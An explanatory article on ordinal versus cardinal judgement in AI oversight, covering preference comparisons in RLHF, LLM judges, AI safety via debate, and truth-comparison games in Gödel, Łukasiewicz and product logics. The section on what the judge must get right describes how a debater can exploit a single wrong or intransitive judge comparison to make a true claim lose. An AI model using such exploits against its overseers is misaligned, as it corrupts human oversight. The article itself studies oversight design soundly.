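# Ordinal and cardinal judgement in AI oversight and debate

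## What comparing and scoring each tell an overseer

An overseer is a person or model that judges what an AI system produces, such as a written answer or the movements of a simulated robot. Developers rely on these judgements to train the system, check it or choose among its outputs. An ordinal judgement, such as "answer A is better than answer B", ranks one item above, below or level with another but doesn't measure the gap between them. A cardinal judgement gives an item, or the gap between two items, a number whose size is meaningful. "Answer A deserves 80 out of 100" is cardinal if the 80 means more than that A ranks above the answers that got 70.

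Comparing is often easier than scoring. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare short clips of an agent's behaviour because, in some domains, people found that easier than giving an absolute score, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning their preferences. Whether comparisons are enough, or an overseer also needs scores, depends on what the overseer wants to find out.

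### What may change without loss

The usual distinction between order and number comes from psychology. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to settle whether human sensation can be measured, and after seven years its members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" means. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, defined measurement as assigning numerals to things by a rule, and argued that different rules produce different kinds of scale. The kind of scale depends on which changes can be made to its numbers without losing the information it represents.

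Applying any increasing function to the values on an ordinal scale preserves their information, because they record only order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where the numbers show only which of two minerals is harder. An interval scale allows only transformations of the form x′ = ax + b, with a positive, which can change both the unit and the zero. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, and converting between them takes an equation of this form. A ratio scale, such as length, allows only a change of unit, because its zero is fixed.

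Suppose two overseers score the same four claims.

| Claim | First scoring | Second scoring | First scoring, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Both scorings rank the claims in the same order, so they are equivalent if only the order carries meaning. They conflict if they are read as interval scales, because the gap between B and C is six times the gap between A and B in the first scoring, but the two gaps are equal in the second. No rescaling of the form ax + b turns one list into the other.

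Comparing averages requires more than the order of the scores. In the first scoring, A and D average 0.5, and so do B and C. Squaring every score preserves the order but puts A and D ahead, 0.41 to 0.34. Taking square roots also preserves the order but puts B and C ahead, 0.67 to 0.63. So if the scores are only ordinal, there is no fact about which pair is better on average. Stevens concluded that, strictly, means and standard deviations should not be used with ordinal scales. He conceded that using them often leads to fruitful results, and that the error grows as the steps on the scale become more unequal.

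Researchers in psychology, sociology, economics and medicine do routinely average such scores. The paper *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal nor Interval* discusses this mismatch between rule and practice and argues that the ordinal/interval distinction is too blunt to guide measurement satisfactorily. That seems right for overseers too, because an overseer may be sure that the gap between B and C is the large one without knowing how many times larger it is.

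### Better supported, true, or better by how much

An overseer may want to know which of two claims is better supported. Both scorings in the table give the same answer, and so does a ranking without scores.

An overseer cannot tell from a ranking alone whether a claim is true, because the best of four true claims and the best of four false ones both rank first. Claim A heads both lists, but an overseer who accepts anything above 0.5 would accept A and B on the first scoring and nothing on the second. An interval scale is not enough by itself either, because its zero is a convention. Subtracting 0.5 from every score preserves all the gaps but makes the old cut-off meaningless. To judge truth, the overseer needs a fixed point, meaning a line or an item whose standing is already known. Comparing a claim against that point might then be enough.

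The third question, how much better one claim or answer is than another, requires knowing the size of the gap between them but not a fixed point on the scale. It comes up whenever someone has to trade one improvement against another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give the example of two language models tested on three prompts. One model corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, and the other gives slightly better answers on the remaining two. The second model wins two to one. But in the example the medical correction is worth 100 units and each small improvement 0.2, so the first model is far better overall, which a count of wins can't show.

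A verdict of "true" or "false" is best described as placing a single claim above or below a threshold. It isn't neatly ordinal, because it doesn't compare two claims, or neatly cardinal, because it gives no magnitude.

### Where overseers compare and where they score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a system using people's preferences instead of a hand-written definition of success. Christiano and colleagues applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. A contractor watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better, that they were equally good, or that they could not be compared. The researchers left the pairs judged incomparable out of the data. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer. The researchers then trained a neural network to assign a numerical reward to each moment of behaviour, so that the rewards predicted the contractors'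 choices, and the agent learned to collect as much reward as it could. They fitted the rewards using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the gap between their hidden scores.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to InstructGPT, a language model that follows written instructions. Their labelers ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, and the reward model learned from these rankings. For evaluation, labelers also rated the overall quality of each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, including whether the response had made something up.

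Many annotators now give judgements that fall between a simple comparison and a score. According to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), they often mark one response as "slightly", "moderately" or "significantly" better than the other. These labels rank the sizes of the gaps between responses, but they do not establish that the step from "slightly" to "moderately" is as large as the step from "moderately" to "significantly".

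Debate is an oversight method for questions that are too hard for the overseer to judge directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum version in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which of them wins. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that honesty becomes the winning policy. In one of the paper's examples, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge only needs to be able to rank any two destinations, without scoring them. Alice can then win only by opening with the best destination, because Bob would beat any lesser one by naming something better.

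In the mathematical part of the same paper, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm that takes in a statement and returns one bit, true or false. Being able to rank holiday destinations does not enable a judge to decide whether a statement is true. Recent experiments also tend to ask the judge for a verdict. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a second model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. The judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect. Because the critic may agree, both debaters can win or both can lose, which would make no sense if the judge had to pick the better speaker.

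Developers also use language models as judges outside debate. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) sorts these judges into pointwise ones, which see a single item, pairwise ones, which choose between two, and listwise ones, which take a whole list. The same model may have to answer in different formats. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the pointwise prompt asks for a single whole number from 0 to 100 that reflects helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, while the pairwise protocol accepts A, B or a tie, together with a rating of the judge's confidence. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise judging is central to collecting preferences, and pointwise scoring matters most where an application needs calibrated absolute judgements. For example, a teacher who must give one student's proof partial credit under a rubric has no second proof to compare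 it with.

Whether a protocol is pointwise or pairwise does not determine whether its judgements are cardinal, though. A pointwise judge may return only a verdict with no cardinal content, and a pairwise judge may give a number for how much better one answer is than the other.

### What a score of 0.4 could mean

People write at least three different quantities as numbers like those in the table.

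A degree of truth is how far a statement holds, from 0 for wholly false to 1 for wholly true. Degrees of truth suit vague statements. If Petr is of middling height, "Petr is tall" may be true to degree 0.6, even when everybody knows his height to the millimetre. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* describes a family of logics in which the degrees of the parts determine the degree of a compound statement. On one standard reading of "and", a conjunction takes the lower of its two parts' degrees. Gödel logic stands out in this family because whether a formula is fully true depends only on the order of the degrees.

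A probability measures uncertainty about a statement, which may itself be perfectly precise. When a fair coin lies hidden under a cup, "it landed heads" has a probability of 0.5 but is either wholly true or wholly false. Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021), in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic*, give a formal reason for distinguishing probability from degree of truth: the probabilities of a compound statement's parts do not determine the probability of the whole. If two statements each have a probability of 0.5, the probability that both are true is 0.5 if they are always true or false together, 0.25 if they are independent and 0 if they cannot both be true. By contrast, if two statements are each true to degree 0.5 and their conjunction takes the lower of the two degrees, the conjunction is always true to degree 0.5.

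A quality score is a number that statisticians assume underlies people's ratings or choices. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, had people do the same tasks by scoring and by comparing. For example, some people rated how relevant an image was to the search term "Internet" on a scale from 0 to 100, while others picked the more relevant of two images. In their statistical models, each item has one quality score, and both kinds of answer are noisy measurements of it. Comparisons determine the scores only up to a shift, so Shah and colleagues make them sum to zero. Some items then have negative scores, so the scores cannot be probabilities or degrees of truth. Quality also need not involve truth, since a fluent, complete and friendly falsehood could score well.

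Claim A's 0.4 in the second scoring can therefore be read in several ways. If it is a probability, it means the claim is more likely false than true. If it is a degree of truth, it means the claim is partly true. If it is a quality score, it ranks A above the other three claims, by some margin if the scale is an interval scale, but doesn't show whether any of the four is true.

### Who supplies the numbers

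When a model judge returns a mark out of 100, the overseer supplies the number. Whitfill and Slocum wanted such numbers to have a meaningful size, so they asked labelers how much they would pay to move from one response to the other, though no money changed hands. They argue that five dollars is worth five times one dollar, whereas a rating of 5 out of 5 is not in any clear sense five times a rating of 1. They gathered these judgements on more than 25,000 pairs of responses, and labelers reported that naming a price took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain comparison.

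In the usual form of learning from human feedback, the overseer supplies only comparisons for training, and the algorithm fits numerical rewards to them. The comparisons do not determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so it has to be chosen separately. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs until the example answers written by labelers averaged zero. That zero is a convention in Stevens's sense. A positive reward on this scale means that a response scored above the average example answer, but it does not show that the response is true.

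In InstructGPT's reward model, the fitted gap between two responses represents only the log odds that a labeler prefers one to the other. Whitfill and Slocum object that these odds may have little to do with how important the difference is. Nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with it, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements about the same size.

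Some training methods don't fit a reward at all. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) presents one that uses comparisons instead of scalar returns. It does still fit Bradley–Terry scores to the states an agent passes through, and uses them as a correction to stabilize learning.

In debate, the debaters can supply the numbers. Irving and colleagues consider how many prime numbers lie below some very large limit. Alice states a total and a count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it in the same way, and they continue until a single number remains. The judge adds and subtracts Alice's figures and finally tests whether that number is prime, but never estimates how many primes there are.

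## Truth comparison games in Gödel logic

Whether a formula of Gödel logic is fully true depends only on the order of the degrees of truth involved, so the logic is useful for studying how much an overseer can judge by comparison alone. Kurt Gödel used versions with finitely many degrees of truth in the early 1930s to prove a result about intuitionistic logic, and Michael Dummett studied the version with infinitely many in 1959.

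### Connectives that only compare

An atom is a statement that contains no connectives. *First-Order Gödel Logics* (Baaz, Preining and Zach, 2018) defines the degree of a compound statement from the degrees of its parts as follows.

| Formula | Degree of truth | If p = 0.7 and q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| p ∧ q ("p and q") | the lower of the two degrees | 0.4 |
| p ∨ q ("p or q") | the higher of the two degrees | 0.7 |
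| p → q ("if p then q") | 1 if p ≤ q, otherwise the degree of q | 0.4 |
| ¬p ("not p") | 1 if p has degree 0, otherwise 0 | 0 |

Negation is shorthand for p → ⊥, where ⊥ is a statement that is always fully false, and its counterpart ⊤ is always fully true. None of the four rules calculates a new number, so every formula's degree is 0, 1 or the degree of one of its atoms. Łukasiewicz logic and product logic, two other graded logics, do arithmetic on the degrees.

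We can see why only order matters by starting with any assignment of degrees to the atoms and stretching the scale with a strictly increasing function h that leaves 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. Stretching doesn't change which of two degrees is lower. The conditional p → q depends on whether p ≤ q, so it either stays at 1 or moves along with q. By induction from the atoms, every formula that had degree x now has degree h(x). Since h sends only 1 to 1, the same formulas are fully true before and after the stretching. Squaring is one such function, so although it reversed a comparison of averages in the earlier table of four claims, it can't change whether a formula of Gödel logic is fully true.

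The ends of the scale have to stay fixed, though. If p rises from 0.9 to 1, it still ranks above q, but it becomes fully true. So the order that matters includes 0 and 1 as well as the atoms, and an overseer has to be able to judge both whether one statement is truer than another and whether a statement is less than fully true.

This reliance on order has strange results. If p and q both have degree 0.7, then p → q has degree 1, but lowering q to 0.69 drops the conditional to 0.69. If "Petr is tall" is true to degree 0.01, "Petr is not tall" is wholly false. A more gradual negation, such as one minus the degree, would need subtraction.

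Baaz and colleagues report an argument by Takeuti that three conditions determine this conditional. First, a conditional is fully true whenever its "if" part is no truer than its "then" part. Second, a conclusion is never less true than the least true of the premises it follows from. Third, B follows from some premises together with A exactly when "if A then B" follows from those premises alone. Now suppose A is truer than B. B follows from B and A, so "if A then B" follows from B and is therefore at least as true as B. B also follows from "if A then B" together with A, so at least one of those two is no truer than B. Since A is truer than B, it must be the conditional. The conditional is therefore exactly as true as B, as in the table.

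### From Hintikka's game to a game of comparisons

Logicians can define truth through a game. In Jaakko Hintikka's game for classical logic, where each atom is either true or false, a proponent defends a formula and an opponent attacks it. The proponent chooses which half of an "or" to continue with, because one true half makes it true, and the opponent chooses at an "and", because one false half makes it false. At a "not", the players drop the "not" and swap roles. The game ends at an atom, and whoever is then the proponent wins if the atom is true. Freiman (2024), in *From Semantic Games to Analytic Calculi*, states that the player who starts as proponent has a winning strategy, a plan that wins whatever the other player does, exactly when the formula is true.

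Fermüller, Lang and Pavlova presented a game of this kind for Gödel logic in 2020. The proponent defends a comparison between two formulas, either F ≤ G ("F is at most as true as G") or F < G ("F is strictly less true than G"), under a given assignment of degrees to the atoms. The players never swap roles. In each round they break down one formula in the claim. If both formulas are compound, a rule they know in advance determines which one they break down. The following table gives the moves for "and" and "or", where ◁ stands for either ≤ or < and means the same sign throughout a row.

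| Current claim | Who chooses | Next claim |
|---|---|---|
| A ∧ B ◁ C | proponent | A ◁ C or B ◁ C |
| C ◁ A ∧ B | opponent | C ◁ A or C ◁ B |
| A ∨ B ◁ C | opponent | A ◁ C or B ◁ C |
| C ◁ A ∨ B | proponent | C ◁ A or C ◁ B |

For example, "A and B" is only as true as the less true of its two parts. If the claim is that "A and B" is at most as true as C, it is enough for one part to be at most as true as C, so the proponent chooses which part to defend. If the claim is that C is at most as true as "A and B", then C must be at most as true as each part, so the opponent chooses which part to test.

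The moves for "if–then" depend on which side of the comparison the conditional is on and whether the comparison is strict. Suppose the proponent claims C ≤ A → B. She can defend A ≤ B, which would make the conditional fully true and so at least as true as C. Or she can defend C ≤ B, which is enough because the conditional is never less true than B.

If she claims A → B < C, then B must be below both A and C. If B were not below A, the conditional would be fully true and nothing could lie above it. The opponent picks which of the two comparisons, B < A or B < C, she has to defend.

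In the other two cases, the proponent chooses first and the opponent may choose next. For A → B ≤ C, the proponent may defend ⊤ ≤ C, meaning that C is fully true, and then the degree of the conditional doesn't matter. Otherwise she must be ready to defend both B < A and B ≤ C, and the opponent picks one. For C < A → B, she may defend C < B. Otherwise she must be ready to defend both A ≤ B, which makes the conditional fully true, and C < ⊤, and the opponent again picks one.

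Each round removes at least one connective, so a play can't have more rounds than the claim has connectives. The play ends with a comparison between two atoms, or between an atom and ⊤ or ⊥. The proponent wins if that comparison holds.

Fermüller and colleagues also include the projection operator Δ. The formula ΔA has degree 1 if A is fully true and degree 0 otherwise, so it too depends only on order. Δ makes it possible to express comparisons as formulas. Roschger (2008) points out in *Dialogue Games for Fuzzy Logics* that no formula of plain Gödel logic has degree 1 when A ≤ B and degree 0 otherwise, but Δ(A → B) does. Similarly, F is strictly below G exactly when ¬Δ(G → F) is fully true. The moves for Δ follow the same pattern as the others. For example, to defend C ≤ ΔA, the proponent shows either that A is fully true or that C is wholly false.

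### One claim, several sets of numbers

Fermüller and colleagues illustrate the game with the claim

p ∧ (p → q) ≤ p ∧ q.

In words, "p, and if p then q" is at most as true as "p and q". If p has degree 0.7 and q has degree 0.4, then p → q has degree 0.4, so both sides have degree 0.4 and the claim holds. The game reaches the same result without anyone calculating the degree of either side.

Suppose the players break down the left-hand formula first. Because it is a conjunction on the left, the proponent chooses between p ≤ p ∧ q and p → q ≤ p ∧ q, and she takes the second. She could now try to show that p ∧ q is fully true, but it isn't, so she lets the opponent choose between q < p and q ≤ p ∧ q. If he takes q < p, the play ends and she wins because 0.4 is below 0.7. If he takes q ≤ p ∧ q, he then chooses between q ≤ p and q ≤ q. Both hold, so she wins either way.

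Now let p be 0.9 and q 0.1, or let p be 0.41 and q 0.40. The gap is 0.8 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, but q < p, q ≤ p and q ≤ q still hold in both, so the same plan wins. Only the outcomes of these comparisons matter to the players, and those outcomes are the same whenever q < p.

If the order of p and q changes, the proponent may need another plan. Suppose p is 0.4 and q is 0.7. The old plan fails because the opponent can choose q < p, which is now false. The proponent should instead open with p ≤ p ∧ q. The opponent must choose between p ≤ p and p ≤ q, and both hold. This opening also works when p and q are equal. So the claim holds for all degrees of p and q, but the proponent has to know how they rank to choose the right opening.

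### Why the proponent can win exactly when the claim holds

Fermüller and colleagues prove that the proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the initial comparison holds. They first show, for each connective, that the current claim holds exactly when the proponent can ensure that every next claim the opponent could choose also holds.

In the claim A → B ≤ C, if A is at most as true as B, the conditional is fully true, so the claim holds exactly when C is fully true. The proponent can then choose ⊤ ≤ C. Her alternative would fail because it requires B < A. If A is truer than B, the conditional has the same degree as B, so the claim holds exactly when B ≤ C. The proponent can then leave the choice to the opponent, since B < A is already true.

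If the claim is true, the proponent can move so that the next claim is also true, whatever the opponent does. She can repeat this until only a true comparison of atoms is left. If the claim is false, each of her options is either false or lets the opponent choose a false claim, so he can keep the claims false until the game ends with a false comparison of atoms. This holds whichever side of the comparison the players break down first, so the order doesn't affect who can win.

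The theorem also covers the question of whether a single statement F is fully true, which the players test by starting with ⊤ ≤ F. They still only make comparisons, but ⊤ provides the fixed point that a ranking alone lacks. They can't ask whether F is more than half true unless the logic gains a constant with degree 0.5.

### Playing without any degrees

The 2020 game starts from known degrees of truth, or at least from a known order of the atoms. Fermüller and Norbert Preining published an earlier game in 2003 that needs neither. It tests whether a formula is valid, meaning fully true under every assignment of degrees.

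As Roschger presents the game, the proponent first claims that a formula F is valid. The opponent replies F < ⊤, which commits him to there being some assignment under which F is not fully true. From then on only the opponent makes assertions, and the proponent attacks them. If she attacks a compound assertion, the opponent must replace it with simpler ones that would make it true, and he chooses how if there is more than one way. The proponent may also combine two of his assertions about atoms. If he has asserted a < b and b ≤ c, she can make him assert a < c.

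She wins as soon as he asserts something that no assignment could make true: a < a, a < ⊥, ⊤ < a or ⊤ ≤ ⊥. He wins if she has nothing left to attack and he has asserted no such contradiction.

Roschger gives the example (a ∧ b) → (b ∧ a). The opponent asserts that this formula is below ⊤. When the proponent attacks, the opponent must assert that b ∧ a is strictly below a ∧ b and that b ∧ a is below ⊤. The proponent then attacks the first of these assertions, and the opponent must assert either b < a ∧ b or a < a ∧ b. If he chooses b, the proponent's next attack makes him assert both b < a and b < b. If he chooses a, he has to assert both a < a and a < b. Either choice commits him to a contradiction, b < b or a < a, so the formula is valid.

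The game goes differently when the formula isn't valid. Suppose the proponent claims that p → (p ∧ q) is valid. The opponent must assert p ∧ q < p and p ∧ q < ⊤. Under attack, he can reduce these to q < p and q < ⊤. The proponent can't chain these assertions, because neither ends with the term that the other begins with, so she has nothing left to attack. The opponent's assertions describe a counter-model, an assignment under which the formula isn't fully true. Any assignment with q below p is one. If p is 0.7 and q is 0.4, for instance, the formula has degree 0.4.

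Fermüller's overview *Dialogue Games for Many-Valued Logics* (2008) gives the two results behind the game. A formula is valid exactly when the proponent has a winning strategy. An assignment makes a formula less than fully true exactly when the opponent has a winning strategy whose comparisons of atoms all agree with that assignment. A single winning strategy need not agree with every counter-model. In the last example, the opponent could have reduced p ∧ q < ⊤ to p < ⊤ instead. He would still win, but his assertions would no longer agree with the counter-model in which p has degree 1 and q has degree 0.4.

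Every play is finite if the proponent may attack each assertion, and each pair she can chain, only once. Both players also see every move, so one of them always has a winning strategy. Roschger wrote a program that searches for a winning strategy for the proponent.

Many people doubt that a particular real number, say 0.63, means anything as a degree of truth. Fermüller argues that one can start from the game's rules instead. Anyone who says that "A and B" is at least as true as C must be prepared to defend both "A is at least as true as C" and "B is at least as true as C". If this rule and the corresponding one for "C is at least as true as 'A and B'" cover all reasoning about "and" in comparisons, then taking the lower degree is the only adequate definition. He concedes that "if–then" is more controversial, but sees no reasonable alternative to the rules if a conditional may depend only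 on how its two parts rank. On this view, the numbers from 0 to 1 are a convenient way of recording an order.

Still, a judge who only checks for contradictions can learn only whether a formula is valid. They can certify that (a ∧ b) → (b ∧ a) is fully true without knowing anything about a or b, but because the formula is true whatever a and b are, they learn nothing about either.

### From winning strategies to proofs

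The 2020 game can also establish validity, but this takes an extra step. The proponent wins p ∧ (p → q) ≤ p ∧ q under every assignment, but her opening move depends on whether q is below p. To show that a claim always holds, she would seem to need a separate strategy for each of infinitely many assignments.

Freiman describes the solution as playing "blindly", without knowing the assignment. A blind player can't always make a good choice, so the rules let her keep a backup copy of the game and try a different option in each copy. Fermüller and colleagues call the resulting position a disjunctive state, a list of comparisons about which the proponent claims only that, whatever the assignment, at least one of them holds. She can keep both options on the list instead of choosing between them. When the choice is the opponent's, the game splits, and she must be able to win every branch. Once a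 list contains only comparisons of atoms, she wins if every assignment makes at least one of them true.

In the example, the proponent begins by keeping both openings, p ≤ p ∧ q and p → q ≤ p ∧ q. Breaking down p ≤ p ∧ q gives the opponent a choice. If he picks p ≤ p, her list contains a comparison that always holds. If he picks p ≤ q, she keeps it on the list and turns to the conditional, p → q.

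If the opponent now picks q < p, the list contains both p ≤ q and q < p, and one of those must hold for any two degrees. If he picks q ≤ p ∧ q instead, that leads to q ≤ p or q ≤ q. In the first case the list contains both q ≤ p and p ≤ q, one of which must hold, and in the second q ≤ q always holds. She therefore wins every branch without learning the degrees of p and q.

This strategy can be written as a tree that, read from the final lists back to the opening claim, is a proof of that claim in a sequents-of-relations calculus. Each line of the proof is a list of comparisons that means "at least one of these holds", and each rule derives a more complex list from simpler ones. Fermüller and colleagues show that a comparison is valid exactly when the proponent has such a winning strategy. A computer can check each final list in time polynomial in its length.

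Their rules differ slightly from those of the existing calculus, which has different versions of two "if–then" rules and additional rules for dropping spare comparisons from a list or merging repeated ones. These differences don't affect which claims can be proved, although the additional rules may make some proofs shorter.

The order of play doesn't matter in this game, but it can in others. Freiman describes a game for hybrid logic, in which formulas can name particular points in a model and a player may have infinitely many names to choose from. If the proponent has to pick a name before her opponent does, she can lose even when her claim holds in every model.

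### What the players and the judge must get right

The theorem for the 2020 game assumes the final comparison of atoms is correct, so a judge who makes that comparison must get it right. In the example with p at 0.7 and q at 0.4, a judge who wrongly denies that q is below p will make the proponent lose a true claim, because the opponent can steer the play to that comparison. This can happen even if the judge gets most comparisons right, as long as the opponent knows which one the judge gets wrong.

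The judge must also be able to compare any two atoms. This comparability is a law of Gödel logic, where (A → B) ∨ (B → A) is fully true whatever A and B are about. As Roschger notes, putting all degrees on one scale means that "I am tall" can always be ranked against "the weather is good today". Real raters may be unable to rank such statements, and the contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments could mark a pair of clips as impossible to compare. The 2020 game has no result for a play that ends with two atoms the judge cannot compare.

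The comparisons must also be transitive. Suppose a judge ranks p below q, q below r, and r below p, with all three below full truth. No assignment of degrees fits these answers. The claim (p → q) ∧ (q → r) ≤ p → r is valid, but the proponent will lose it before this judge. If she defends p ≤ r, the judge rejects it. If she relies on p → q or q → r instead, the opponent can ask for q < p or r < q respectively, which the judge also rejects. Because each play ends with a single comparison, the cycle may go unnoticed. In the 2003 game, if the opponent asserted the same three comparisons, the proponent could chain them to force him to assert p < p.

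The theorem establishes only that a winning strategy exists. Even with a perfect judge, the players still have to find it. If p is 0.7 and q is 0.4, a proponent who opens with p ≤ p ∧ q loses when the opponent replies with p ≤ q, which is false. An opponent who misses this reply can let the false claim win. The judge may be able to compare only atoms, but the players need to understand the compound formulas. AI debate relies on roughly the same division of labour.

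Finally, someone has to put the claim into logical form before the game begins, and its connectives have to behave as Gödel logic prescribes. They don't if the judge's numbers are probabilities. Suppose two fair coins are tossed independently. Let A be the statement that the first landed heads, B the statement that the second did, and C a statement with probability 0.4. The proponent claims that C is at most as probable as "A and B". This is false, because the probability that both coins landed heads is 0.25. But the opponent may only choose between C ≤ A and C ≤ B, and both hold, since 0.4 is below 0.5. So the proponent wins with a false claim, although every comparison of atoms is correct.

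## Graded logics in which order is not enough

In the coin example, the proponent wins a false claim because the probability of "A and B" isn't the lower of the probabilities of A and B. The degree of truth of "A and B" need not be the lower of the two degrees either. Łukasiewicz logic and product logic use the same scale from 0 to 1 as Gödel logic, but their connectives do arithmetic on the degrees. A judge who knows only how the atoms rank therefore can't always tell which of two compound statements is truer.

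### Adding and multiplying degrees

Let A have degree x and B have degree y. In all three logics, "if A then B" is fully true when x ≤ y, but the other rules differ.

| Logic | "A and B" | "If A then B", when x > y | Both values at x = 0.8, y = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 1 − x + y | 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Product | x × y | y ÷ x | 0.4 and 0.625 |
| Gödel | the lower of x and y | y | 0.5 and 0.5 |

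Roschger derives the conditional from "and" in the same way for each logic. If A has degree x and B has degree y, then the degree of "if A then B" is the highest z for which joining z and x by "and" gives at most y. When x is 0.8 and y is 0.5, Łukasiewicz logic requires 0.8 + z − 1 ≤ 0.5, so the conditional has degree 0.7. Product logic requires 0.8 × z ≤ 0.5, so the conditional has degree 0.625.

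The difference grows with the number of statements. If ten premises are each true to degree 0.9, their conjunction has degree 0.9 in Gödel logic and about 0.35 in product logic. In Łukasiewicz logic it has degree 0, because the ten shortfalls of 0.1 add up to 1.

Arithmetic also makes the conditional change less abruptly. If p stays at 0.7 and q slips from 0.7 to 0.69, the Łukasiewicz conditional drops from 1 to 0.99, while the Gödel conditional drops from 1 to 0.69. Roschger notes that the Łukasiewicz "and" is the only continuous "and" of this general kind whose conditional is continuous everywhere. The product conditional, for example, jumps at zero. When q is wholly false, p → q is fully true if p is also wholly false, but wholly false if p is even slightly true.

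### The same order with different verdicts

Suppose A is truer than B, and B is truer than C. The following table gives two sets of degrees that fit this order, and the degree of "A and B" in each logic.

| Degrees of A, B and C | Łukasiewicz | Product | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With the higher degrees, "A and B" is truer than C in all three logics. With the lower degrees, it is still truer than C in Gödel logic but less true than C in the other two. So in those two logics, "if A and B, then C" is fully true with the lower degrees but not with the higher ones, even though A, B and C rank in the same order both times. A procedure that uses only the ranking of A, B, C, 0 and 1 therefore can't give the right answer in both cases.

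Baaz and colleagues describe Łukasiewicz logic as a logic of "absolute or metric comparison" and Gödel logics as logics of relative comparison. Product logic lies between them. Squaring every degree, or raising it to any other positive power, doesn't change which sentences are truer than others in product logic. If x × y is greater than z, then x² × y² is greater than z², and the conditional behaves the same way. In Łukasiewicz logic, squaring can reverse the order of two sentences. If A and B both have degree 0.7 and C has degree 0.3, "A and B" has degree 0.4 and is truer than C. After squaring, A and B each have degree 0.49, so "A and B" has degree 0 and is less true than C, which has degree 0.09.

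Łukasiewicz logic can even locate a single statement p on the scale. The negation ¬p has degree 1 − p, so ¬p → p is fully true exactly when p is at least half true. If & is the Łukasiewicz "and", (¬p & ¬p) → p is fully true exactly when p is at least one third true. Three copies of ¬p give a threshold of a quarter, four give a fifth, and so on.

### Giles's game

In the 1970s, the mathematical physicist Robin Giles devised a game that gives these numbers a practical meaning. He wanted a logic for physical theories, such as quantum mechanics, in which repeating an experiment can give a different result. A physicist might say that an experiment succeeds with probability above one half, but checking this as a claim about long-run frequencies would take infinitely many trials. Giles instead defined the "tangible meaning" of an assertion as an obligation that the speaker takes on by making it,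 and he made that obligation a bet.

In *Giles's Game and the Proof Theory of Łukasiewicz Logic*, Fermüller and Metcalfe let each atom stand for a repeatable experiment with a fixed chance of failing, called its risk. An atom with degree 0.8 has a risk of 0.2, and the experiment for ⊥ always fails. Whoever asserts an atom agrees to pay the other player €1 if the experiment fails. A player who asserts the same atom twice faces two separate trials and may have to pay twice.

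The proponent begins by asserting a formula, and the opponent begins with no assertions. Unlike in the truth comparison game, both players may come to assert things, and each can challenge the other's compound assertions:

- A player who asserts "if A then B" must assert B if the other player asserts A. The other player may instead decline, and the conditional then drops out of the game.
- A player who asserts "A or B" must assert one of them, and chooses which.
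- A player who asserts A ∧ B, where ∧ takes the lower degree as in Gödel logic, must assert one of them, and the other player chooses which.
- A player who asserts A & B must either assert both or pay €1.

Each compound assertion leaves the game once a player has dealt with it, and play continues until only atomic assertions remain. Under the principle of limited liability, no single assertion commits a player to an expected loss of more than €1. *Re-visiting Giles's Game* (Fermüller, 2022) explains that Giles used this principle to defend his rule for ∧, under which a player asserts only one part. Giles had no rule for &. Under Fermüller's rule for &, the player either asserts both parts or pays €1 instead.

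At the end, the proponent wins if the sum of her risks is no higher than the sum of the opponent's. Suppose the opponent has asserted p once and the proponent has asserted q twice. If both atoms have a risk of 0.5, she expects to pay €1 and receive €0.50, so she loses. If p has a risk of 0.8 and q a risk of 0.3, she expects to pay €0.60 and receive €0.80, so she wins. The result depends on the expected payments, not on what happens in one set of trials. If both players have asserted p, the proponent wins even though her trial might fail and his succeed.

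### Where addition enters

The winning condition compares two numbers, but each number is a sum. If A has degree 0.9 and B has degree 0.8, a proponent who asserts both expects to pay €0.10 + €0.20 = €0.30. One minus 0.30 is 0.7, the degree of A & B in Łukasiewicz logic. If the degrees are 0.4 and 0.3, asserting both would cost her an expected €1.30, so she pays €1 instead and the conjunction has degree 0. Limited liability explains why the formula x + y − 1 stops at zero.

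The conditional works similarly. Suppose the proponent asserts p → q, with p at 0.8 and q at 0.5. The opponent attacks by asserting p, which makes the proponent assert q. She expects to pay €0.50 and receive €0.20, a net loss of €0.30, which again matches a degree of 0.7. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.8, the same attack would earn the proponent €0.30 on average, so the opponent declines, nobody pays, and the conditional is fully true.

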